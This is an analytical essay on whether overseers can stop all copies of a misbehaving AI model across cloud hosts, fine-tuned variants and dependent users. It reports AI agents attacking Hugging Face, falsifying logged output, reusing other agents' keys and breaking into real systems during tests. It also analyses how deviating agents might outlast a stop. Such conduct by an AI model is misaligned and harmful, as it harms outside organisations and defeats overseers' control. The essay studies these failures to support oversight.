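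A developer also has better records than the police usually have. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. These let them trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. Hugging Face had its own records, and Schneier (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions from logs in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

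The transcripts, though, were missing a little under a tenth of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7 percent of them contained output that agents had falsified. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents did this only in small tests. There was also far too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of it to other AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These AI readers made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

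OpenAI is also conducting a much larger review of its models' activity. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company is searching about 50 petabytes of data, expects the search to take months, and has notified more than 100 organisations. An overseer can stop the agents long before it finds everything they left behind. Until the search is over, it must either keep the model off or restart it under restrictions that assume something is still there. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests after two days, before its leaders understood what the message board was for.

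## What changes when the model runs on several hosts?

In July 2026, OpenAI could end its agents' runs without asking anyone else because they ran in its own research systems. A customer's agents may be harder to stop, because customers can often get the same model from several companies, each of which runs it on its own machines and relies on its own staff to stop it.

OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra, for example, through ChatGPT, its own API (the interface to which other companies' programs send requests), and two cloud platforms, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Astra is a closed model, meaning OpenAI doesn't publish its weights. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), customers of Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, get Astra from Amazon's own inference engine. Nobody can run a model without its weights, so Astra's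 must be loaded on machines that AWS operates.

Each host also decides when to open a model to its customers. AWS made Astra generally available on 8 September. Microsoft first offered it only through a limited access programme, then opened it to all customers of its Foundry service later that month, as it announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

A single host may run the model in many places. A Bedrock customer can have requests to Astra answered in Oregon, within a US group of data centres, or wherever in the world AWS has capacity. AWS's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists the worldwide option at a price about 9 percent lower. AWS controls all these data centres, so an overseer still has only one company to contact.

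Some companies that sell access to a model may not run it themselves. Snowflake, which stores and analyses business data, offers Astra inside what it calls its secure perimeter. That could mean Astra runs on Snowflake's own machines, or that Snowflake has a protected connection to someone else's. A reseller that only forwards requests loses the model as soon as its host does, so an overseer probably has to reach fewer companies than the number selling Astra.

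| Arrangement | Who runs the weights | Who can stop the model there |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own apps and API | The developer, often on rented machines | The developer |
| A cloud service such as Bedrock | The cloud company | The cloud company, by its own decision or at the developer's request |
| A reseller that forwards requests | The host behind the reseller | The reseller for its own customers, the host for everyone |
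| A separate cloud for government work | The cloud company | The cloud company's staff for that cloud |
| An installation with no outside connection | The customer or a contractor | Someone on the site |

Some of the most capable models already run on separate government clouds. In September, AWS added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to GovCloud, which serves American public bodies and regulated industries and is kept separate from AWS's ordinary regions (AWS, 2026). If a government ran a model in a building with no link to outside networks, the developer could only ask the people there to switch it off.

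### Who switched off Claude Fable 5?

When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic needed other companies' help to withdraw the model everywhere. AWS (2026) told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status notice, shows that AWS announced this at 9:26 p.m. Washington time, about four hours after the order arrived. Anthropic's own API kept answering Simon Willison's script for another half hour. The notice doesn't give the time when access on Bedrock ended, but Anthropic had evidently contacted AWS before fully cutting off access through its own API.

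GitHub (2026) also offered Fable 5 through its programming assistant, Copilot, and suspended it the same day. The model had probably become unavailable on Google's and Microsoft's clouds too, because Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) lists both, along with AWS, among the services where it had not yet returned after the government lifted the order. At least some customers of AWS's Bedrock service regained access quickly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes trying the model there on 1 July, the day it returned to Anthropic's own products.

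Bedrock's published dates did not protect customers from the suspension. In *Claude Fable 5*, AWS promises not to retire the model before June 2027 and to provide a wind-down period of at least six months first. Access ended three days after launch, so these dates evidently cover only routine retirement. Contracts between developers and cloud companies are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether AWS had to do what Anthropic asked, or how quickly.

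Routine retirement usually happens one channel at a time. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026 but keep it in the API. GitHub (2026) set 1 September as the date for dropping several Claude models from Copilot, but let individual subscribers on annual plans keep one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model removed from one product may therefore still be running in several others. An overseer who wants to stop a faulty model needs a complete, up-to-date list of the places where it runs.

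### What if one host is late?

Suppose that agents using one model are spread evenly over several hosts, and that each host independently has a 95 percent chance of stopping the model within an hour of being asked. With n hosts, the chance that all stop it within the hour is 0.95^n, and the chance that none does is 0.05^n.

| Hosts | Expected share of agents stopped | Chance that every host has stopped the model | Chance that no host has |
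|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | About 1 in 3 million |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | Practically zero |

The expected share matters most when the harm depends on how many agents are still working. If 10,000 agents are sending false invoices, an average of 500 will still be sending them after an hour, whether they run on one host or twenty. Extra hosts help here because they make a complete failure much less likely. With a single host, there is a one in twenty chance that all 10,000 agents carry on.

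With twenty hosts, the chance that at least one is still running the model after an hour is almost two in three. This matters more when a few agents could continue the whole project. Agents on that host might take over the stopped agents' notes and passwords, as agents on a different model did with leftover keys in July.

If the late hosts are merely slow, this problem soon shrinks. If each late host has the same 95 percent chance of acting in a second hour, the chance that all twenty hosts have stopped the model by the end of it rises from 36 to 95 percent. But the agents on the last host have still had an extra hour, which may be long enough to copy what they need elsewhere.

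Real hosts would not act independently. They might all be waiting for the same person at the developer to send the request, and if that person hesitates, none of them will stop. When hosts tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all twenty stop in time rises above 36 percent, but the chance that none of them does also rises.

Twenty hosts are still far fewer targets than ten thousand marchers. If police had a 95% chance of stopping each marcher within the hour, they would still have to identify and find about 500 people. An overseer who misses one host knows which company it is and can telephone its staff, so stopping twenty hosts separately is still manageable.

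### Cloud companies as enforcers

A cloud company can also stop a model when the developer hasn't asked it to. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) made an early case for involving cloud companies in regulation. They argue that these companies can help a regulator by keeping AI systems secure, keeping records, checking what customers are doing, and acting against those who break the rules. Cloud companies already know roughly how much computing each customer uses and in what pattern, which can be enough to distinguish the training of a large model from its everyday use without reading the customer's data.

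Their main example was a 2023 US executive order under which the government had begun planning record-keeping rules for cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The cloud companies have since taken on part of the role under their own terms of service.

On Bedrock, for instance, the people who can check for misconduct have changed. Customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic, which required that this material be kept for 30 days and that humans be able to review it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform* that, for Fable 5.1, Amazon's own staff may review this material for safety. Amazon might notice misconduct that Anthropic would have missed. But if Anthropic no longer receives the material, detecting misconduct on Bedrock may depend largely on Amazon.

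A host that only follows the developer's instructions adds a step that can fail, so a stop is less likely than if the developer could switch off the host's copy directly. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the developer decides in time to stop a model, and a 95 percent chance that the host then carries out the request. That makes the chance of a stop 76 percent. A host that also watches for trouble and acts on its own evidence can make up for a developer's hesitation. If it decides to act in half of the cases where the developer doesn't, the chance that somebody decides rises to 90 percent, and the chance of a stop to about 86 percent. The host can stop only the copies on its own machines, though, so the developer or an authority would still have to tell the other hosts.

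Hosts sometimes group agents by customer rather than by model. A cloud company that finds a customer breaking its rules may act against that customer's whole project, which can include thousands of users' accounts. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) explain that, since November 2026, businesses that build on Gemini models can attach an anonymous code for the user to every request. Google can then trace a violation to one user and is less likely to penalise the whole project. This spares innocent users but, like dissolving a single A-corp, doesn't fix any fault in the model's weights.

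One host can also withdraw many models at once. On 17 June 2026, a faulty configuration change made most of Copilot's frontier chat models unavailable in all regions for about 70 minutes, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026). Customers could still switch to the remaining models. Although the outage was accidental, it shows that a company offering many models may have a single point of control over most of them, whatever safeguards the developers have built.

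### When governments disagree

Waiting another hour helps if a host is slow, but not if it refuses to comply. If five hosts each run an equal share of the agents and one refuses permanently, the overseer can never stop more than 80 percent of them. Better engineering won't change that if the host's own government supports the refusal or forbids the host to comply.

In June the hosts did comply with the US order, even abroad. AWS had offered Fable 5 through Bedrock from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm, and it withdrew the model in every region. Anthropic and AWS are both American companies, so the order was enough to remove the model from machines in Sweden. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls.

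Other governments noticed how much they depended on that decision. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report, quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on the British customers who had lost access. He linked the episode to technological sovereignty, a country's ability to run important technology without another country's permission, and mentioned a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. A country that wants such sovereignty might insist on hosts that no foreign government can command. It would be safer from a foreign shutdown, but a model with a dangerous fault could keep running there after everyone else had stopped it.

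The opposite case is just as awkward. Suppose a European authority orders every host in Europe to stop a model that keeps breaking into hospital networks. The same model could still run in Oregon and reach those hospitals over the internet. The authority would need help from the developer or from the American government, and either might disagree about how serious the fault was. (For weights that anyone can download, even full agreement between governments and developers would not bring back the copies.)

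OpenAI built a system called Control Room for its own research computers. A developer could rely less on each host's cooperation by extending a similar system to outside hosts. One decision by the developer would then take effect at every host whose engines checked with the system. But a broken connection to the developer would halt the model for all the hosts' customers, and a government worried about foreign shutdowns would have another reason to object, because the shutdown would be controlled from another country.

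## Does a measure against one model reach its fine-tuned variants?

Even if every host obeys an order to stop a model, some of their customers may be using a fine-tuned variant of it. An insurer, for example, might train a general model further on old claims letters so that it writes in the company's style. Suppose the original model turns out to use any password it comes across, even without permission. The overseer needs to find out separately whether stopping the original also stops the insurer's variant and whether the variant misuses passwords too.

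| | The variant has the fault | The variant lacks the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The stop reaches it | An insurer's variant runs on the original's weights and misuses passwords too. Both stop. | A law firm's variant runs on the original's weights, but its extra training removed the habit. It stops anyway. |
| The stop doesn't reach it | A hospital has its own file of weights, and its variant goes on misusing passwords. | A bank has its own file of weights, and its extra training removed the habit. It keeps working and does no harm. |

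The law firm loses a tool that had nothing wrong with it, but the overseer can test the tool and give it back. The hospital's variant is more dangerous, because the overseer has to stop it separately and may not know it exists.

### Adapters and separate weights

A model's weights form large rectangular grids of numbers, called matrices. A common way to fine-tune a model, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves these matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for a corrected matrix as

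W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

W₀ is the original matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts. The rank r is their narrow dimension, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

An adapter can't produce any output without the base weights it modifies. A host can load the base model once and apply a different adapter for each customer. If the host stops running that base, all of those variants stop too. The host can also detach one customer's adapter, which leaves that customer with the plain base model and doesn't affect anyone else.

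Full fine-tuning changes the numbers in W₀ itself and produces a new file as large as the original. Merging, in which someone adds the correction to W₀ once and saves the sum, has the same result. Such a variant runs without the parent's file, so it has to be stopped separately. A developer that hosts a hundred of these variants can still stop them all with one instruction that lists them. If a hundred customers have the files on their own machines, each customer has to stop its own variant. The developers of openly available models such as Llama and Qwen can't withdraw the variants that other people make from those models.

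Customers may not know which sort of variant they have. Nief and colleagues complain that OpenAI gives no details of how its fine-tuning service works, while *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it as full-weight fine-tuning. Either way, OpenAI can stop the variants as long as they stay on its servers, but it would need to know whether blocking the base model would be enough to stop them.

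### What a rollback does to an adapter

An adapter is a correction to particular weights, so a rollback can stop it from working properly. Suppose one weight is 5 in the current base, but 7 works best for the insurer's claims letters, so the trained adapter adds 2. If the developer goes back to a version in which the weight was 4, the adapter turns it into 6, a value that nobody has trained or tested. Real models have billions of weights that affect one another, so it is hard to predict how much such mismatches matter. An adapter may still work if the two versions are very similar, but it can't be applied if their matrices have different sizes.

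The safe course is to retrain the adapter on the earlier version and test the result. That takes time, and the customer must still have the training data. In the meantime, the insurer could use the earlier version without an adapter and put up with letters in the wrong style.

### Finding a model's descendants

A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can record which customer trained which version. Once the weights leave the developer's servers, an overseer depends on what other people choose to disclose. A variant's published description may name its architecture, meaning the general design of its matrices and how they connect, but this isn't enough to identify the original model, because two models with the same architecture can have entirely different weights.

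An overseer who has the weights of both the original model and the variant can compare them directly. If someone made the variant by merging an adapter into the original, the difference between the two versions of a weight matrix has a very low rank, which would be extremely unlikely if the models were unrelated. Full fine-tuning leaves a less distinctive pattern, but light training usually keeps most weights close to their original values.

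Without the files, the overseer can look at the models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that erred at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. A Llama model that can process images and an earlier text-only Llama, probably its parent, did so 97 percent of the time.

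A gap between 60 and 97 percent over hundreds of shared mistakes can't be due to chance, but it may have a cause other than descent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. A match like this gives an overseer grounds to demand the companies' records, but it doesn't prove that one model comes from the other.

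### Faults that pass through training data

Knowing a variant's ancestry helps to predict its faults, because some traits pass easily between models with the same base. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. According to Nief and colleagues, the researchers kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on them. The student had not seen the teacher's instructions, but it sometimes came to prefer the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and a small Qwen model.

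The strength of the effect depends on the kind of fine-tuning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues trained student models on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with full fine-tuning. The variants that are easiest to stop along with their parent may therefore also be the most likely to pick up a trait this way.

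Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA, because it was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they chose the best training speed for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose, and other methods that restrict how far a model can change also strengthened transfer. Full fine-tuning seems to need far more data to produce the effect, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did observe it under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small model.

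Tang and colleagues also measured how much a common origin matters. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and recorded how much those students' probability of naming it had risen.

| What teacher and student had in common (Pythia) | Students above every control | Typical rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
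| The same starting weights, but training data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was usually tiny, although the largest rise in the last group was 61 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that transfer is usually weak because the trait acts like a push on the model's internal activity in a direction that is partly specific to that model.

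This gives an overseer another reason to keep a faulty version's work out of later training. If that version wrote some of the insurer's training data, retraining the adapter on those data after a rollback could bring the fault back, even if the text looks harmless. The earlier version is closely related to the faulty one, which favours transfer. Nobody knows how likely this is for serious misconduct, since a tendency to break into computers is much more complicated than having a favourite animal.

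The effect can also depend on context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, under its usual standing instructions, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers about favourite animals when given the same instructions, and in 13 percent without them. An overseer who tested such a variant without the instructions used in training might conclude that it had hardly changed.

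### Variants that go wrong when their parent doesn't

Fine-tuning can also create a fault that the parent model did not have. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) write in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model had already had safety training, and that it gave harmful answers to remarks as ordinary as "I am bored".

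Later experiments measured how much variants differ from their parent models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning on risky financial advice and gave them 40.7 percent of the time afterwards. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found that training on insecure code worsened the conduct of two GPT models with full-weight fine-tuning and two Qwen models with adapters, so the effect doesn't depend on using either method.

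The effect depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But when its researchers trained openly available models on insecure code twice each, six never showed the effect and three showed it in only one run.

Misalignment is also difficult to measure because researchers usually have another AI model judge the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular artistic tastes, and about 5 percent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that a particular set of training data is dangerous, but a rate of 40 percent is hard to dismiss.

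If only one variant is at fault, the overseer should detach its adapter, or stop the variant if it has its own weights, rather than withdraw the parent and disrupt everyone else's service. The case is harder when many customers independently train on similar material. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned the same small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme-sports recommendations. The three variants gave misaligned answers to questions about other subjects between 27 and 35 percent of the time.

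The three variants also went wrong partly through the same components. Haseeb and Tahir ranked each variant's attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, by how much they pushed it towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three variants. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the financial variant's top five heads with the parent's, the variant's rate of misaligned answers fell from 50.7 to 12.5 percent. That test used only nine questions, but it raises the possibility that one repair could help variants that went wrong separately.

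Most businesses don't train their models on dangerous advice. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and found some broad misalignment even when they used only the answers readers rated highest, though the lowest-rated answers had a stronger effect.

Testing may also miss a faulty variant. *Conditional misalignment (2026)* describes models that researchers trained on a mixture of insecure code and well-behaved answers. The models seemed fine in standard tests but misbehaved when the researchers added instructions for a coding assistant. They misbehaved more when the mixture contained more insecure code. An overseer therefore has to test each variant with the instructions its customer uses.

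It takes about 3,000 clean runs to be reasonably sure that a model misbehaves less than once in a thousand runs, so testing a hundred variants takes 300,000. If the parent has a dangerous fault, it is probably better to stop all its known descendants first and restore each one once it passes testing.

### When separate models fail alike

Models can make the same mistakes without sharing a parent. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

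This makes it risky to have one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that several AI agents may agree only because they share a blind spot. An overseer who asks the parent model to examine its variants could miss the faults that the parent shares with them. But a high correlation in wrong answers to exam questions doesn't establish a high correlation in misconduct.

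There is some evidence of similar misconduct in different models, though it comes from an uncontrolled setting. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. The tests asked the models to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing company.

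Three models each reached a different organisation. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, got into a database, and continued in all four runs after concluding that the company was real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

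If Anthropic had noticed only what Mythos 5 did, going back to the older Opus 4.7 would have been no safer in these tests. Opus 4.7 was the model that persisted after recognising a real target.

Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, and it doesn't say in its account how closely the three models are related. All three had received the same false information, so the common cause may have been the tests more than anything in the weights. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Anthropic stopped the tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and this measure covered every model. The earliest incidents dated from April.

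### Will advanced AI systems be nearly identical?

When GPT-3 was still a leading model, researchers on an AI alignment forum debated how similar advanced AI systems would be. Some expected them to be nearly identical in the respects that matter, because competitors tend to copy a design that works, as air forces did with fighter planes in the Second World War. They also thought copying the design's safety training was the cautious choice. On this view, fine-tuning mostly sets which task a general system performs and doesn't change its underlying aims. The advanced systems would then be either all safe or all unsafe, and unsafe ones could easily coordinate and wait for a good moment to act together.

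Critics answered that it makes little sense to call systems similar without saying in what respect. They expected systems to have much the same algorithms but different fine-tuning data, which they thought would heavily affect how each system behaved. They also denied that similarity guarantees cooperation. People are built much alike and still fight, and even identical systems can come into conflict if they have indexical goals, meaning that each seeks something for itself.

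The reply was that systems working for different people will have some conflicting aims, but much less conflict than humans have. If training goes wrong, the same methods should produce similar faulty goals each time, so the faulty systems would have less to fight about. The critics saw no reason to expect the faulty goals to match.

Later experiments support part of each position. Fine-tuning can change conduct, since a model whose misaligned rate rises from zero to 40.7 percent has learned more than which task to perform. But Haseeb and Tahir's variants went wrong in similar ways despite having different training data, and models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. None of these experiments measured whether the models would cooperate, so they neither strengthen nor weaken the argument about conflicting aims.

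### How much does variety protect deviators?

Variety among fine-tuned models protects deviating agents from a common stop only if it forces the overseer to make more decisions. A hundred adapters on one base model require no extra decisions, and a hundred separate files on the developer's servers require few extra if the developer's records are complete. A hundred files on customers' machines require a hundred decisions. In the toy model, each agent's risk in that last case was 0.63 when the overseer had to detect each unit's misconduct separately. Good records of which variants came from which model raise the risk again, because one detection then justifies action against the whole family. The protection becomes strong when the weights are public, because nobody has a full list of the variants or the power to stop them.

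Variety does more to keep agents from all deviating at once. Suppose each of twenty variants has a 30 percent chance of being faulty. If either all of them inherit the fault or none do, all twenty are faulty 30 percent of the time. If their chances are independent, all twenty are faulty only about once in 29 billion cases, but at least three are faulty about 96 percent of the time. Real variants of one parent fall between these extremes. The overseer of a varied group should therefore expect to see faults in some agents more often, and in all of them less often, than with identical agents. Faults in only some agents also give a warning that identical agents might not.

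Once several variants have deviated, however, their differences do little to prevent them from cooperating. Agents can exchange passwords and plain-language notes without having the same weights, and in July 2026 agents running on one OpenAI model used keys that agents running on another had left behind. Conflicting instructions may do more than different weights to prevent cooperation.

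## Would overseers stop every copy when many people depend on them?

An overseer who can find every host and every variant of a faulty model may still leave it running, because stopping it also stops the copies that behave well. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 working copies are using passwords without permission. The overseer can switch off the whole model with one decision, but the other 9,900 copies would then stop writing claims letters, checking payrolls and summarising court filings for people who have done nothing wrong.

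Overseers may hesitate to stop every copy of a model that many people depend on. This may be the most serious objection to the argument about copies, because it applies even if the switch works perfectly. Stopping every copy at once is easy, but it disrupts the people who rely on the model, and the disruption grows as they rely on it more.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

Let q be the share of copies that deviate, h the harm that each of them does in an hour, and v the value of an hour's work by a copy that behaves. Let s be the share of that value that a substitute, such as an earlier version of the model, can supply. A stop prevents more harm than it causes if

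qh > (1 − q)(1 − s)v.

The table shows how many times larger than v the hourly harm h must be before a stop is worthwhile.

| Share of copies that deviate | With no substitute | With a substitute that does 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 |

If an hour of good work is worth $20 and 1 percent of the copies deviate, each deviating copy must do at least $1,980 of harm an hour to justify stopping every copy when there is no substitute. Breaking into a company's network could easily do that much harm, but writing rude letters probably wouldn't.

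The total number of copies cancels out, because a model with a million copies does a hundred times as much useful work as one with ten thousand and, if the same share deviates, a hundred times as much harm. Each further copy that deviates strengthens the case for a stop. So dependence can protect the copies only by raising v or lowering s.

An insurer that has just started using a model can go back to having clerks write its letters. Five years later, the clerks may have left, along with anyone who remembers how the old system worked. An hour without the model then costs the insurer much more than it pays for an hour of the model's work.

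A crisis can raise v further. For example, some copies of a model might break into hospital networks while the hospitals' security teams use the same model to find and fix the weaknesses. Switching off every copy would stop the attacks, but it would also take the model away from the security teams when they need it most.

The inequality also gives everyone's gains and losses equal weight, but a developer might not. A developer that withdraws a popular model loses revenue and perhaps customers, while much of the harm from leaving the model on may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face in July. A developer that gives its own losses more weight than other people's will wait too long to withdraw the model, even if it estimates q and h correctly.

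### What happened when people lost a model

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return at the end of the month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to measure what programmers lose when they suddenly lose access to a model. They studied over 36,000 users of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared Monday-to-Thursday activity in the weeks before and after the ban, and checked whether it changed differently in Italy than in the other three countries.

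Overall output didn't change measurably. Italian users' chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or a request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4 percent. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. This effect then shrank. One possible explanation is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

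An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), had a much more alarming result. It reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent for two working days. But the fall was only in the chance that a user published a new release of a program, which averaged 2.4 percent a day, and only among users who listed an employer or another organisation. The other measures of output did not change significantly.

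The ban was a mild test, partly because Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, and searches for VPNs jumped after the ban. A VPN wouldn't help if the developer stopped the model itself. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few businesses can have reorganised their work around it. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much harm stopping a major model would do in 2026, though it shows that loud complaints can accompany a small loss of output.

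Users' complaints can still lead a company to reverse a decision. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Some users had built their routines around the older model, and others had grown attached to its manner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within about a day that paying subscribers could have it back, and it returned within a week.

Many users refused the substitute OpenAI offered, even though the company considered it better. But OpenAI wasn't retiring GPT-4o to remove a danger, so bringing it back had few drawbacks for the company. This case therefore doesn't show whether the same protests would have brought back a model that was breaking into computers. OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day.

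A large organisation can take much longer to give up a model. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave them six months to switch (Engadget, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Defense Department's own order, issued on 6 March, required removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

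The courts then complicated both orders. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Rita Lin, a judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Defense Department's exclusion of Claude under a different law. After that ruling, a spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

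The episode suggests that the Defense Department found Claude hard to replace, though it doesn't test whether the government would stop a dangerous model, because no copy of Claude had misbehaved. The department called Claude a significant supply chain risk, yet allowed up to six months to remove it. Days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Some agencies never acted on the president's order, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

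Because of the lawsuits, we can't tell how much of the delay came from dependence. But when the same government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, the model was unavailable in under five hours. Anthropic and its customers bore most of the burden in that case.

### Companies that are too costly to charge

Prosecutors face a similar choice when a conviction could destroy a company whose employees and customers are mostly innocent. In March 2002, American prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about the energy company Enron. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. Nearly all of its roughly 28,000 U.S. employees had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not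 recover.

Prosecutors afterwards used deferred prosecution more often. Under this arrangement, a company admits the facts, pays a penalty and accepts supervision, and the prosecutors later drop the charge. The bank HSBC got such an agreement in 2012, after failing to stop Mexican drug traffickers from laundering money through it. The following year, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some institutions were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a charge might damage the national or even the world economy. He later backed away from that statement.

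The fear may have been exaggerated. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had gone out of business because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. In 2014, the banks Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to crimes and stayed in business. Prosecutors had first consulted the regulators who could have taken away the banks' licences.

Overseers of AI models could make the same mistake if they rely on one memorable disaster to judge how much harm a stop would do. They could also follow the later prosecutors' example and arrange in advance for essential services to continue. Overseers can switch a model back on if the stop proves unnecessary, whereas Andersen's clients didn't return when its conviction was overturned.

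### The pauses of 2026

Developers do stop their models' work, and they did so repeatedly in 2026.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Products, and research without those tools | A limited way of running code returned fairly soon, and other jobs returned one by one |
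| Anthropic, July to August | External hacking tests, and training in higher-risk environments | Products and lower-risk training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Some internal work with the unreleased Astra, and training that prepares new models for release | Products, and work on other models | Two weeks for the training, and until 28 August for the largest planned run |
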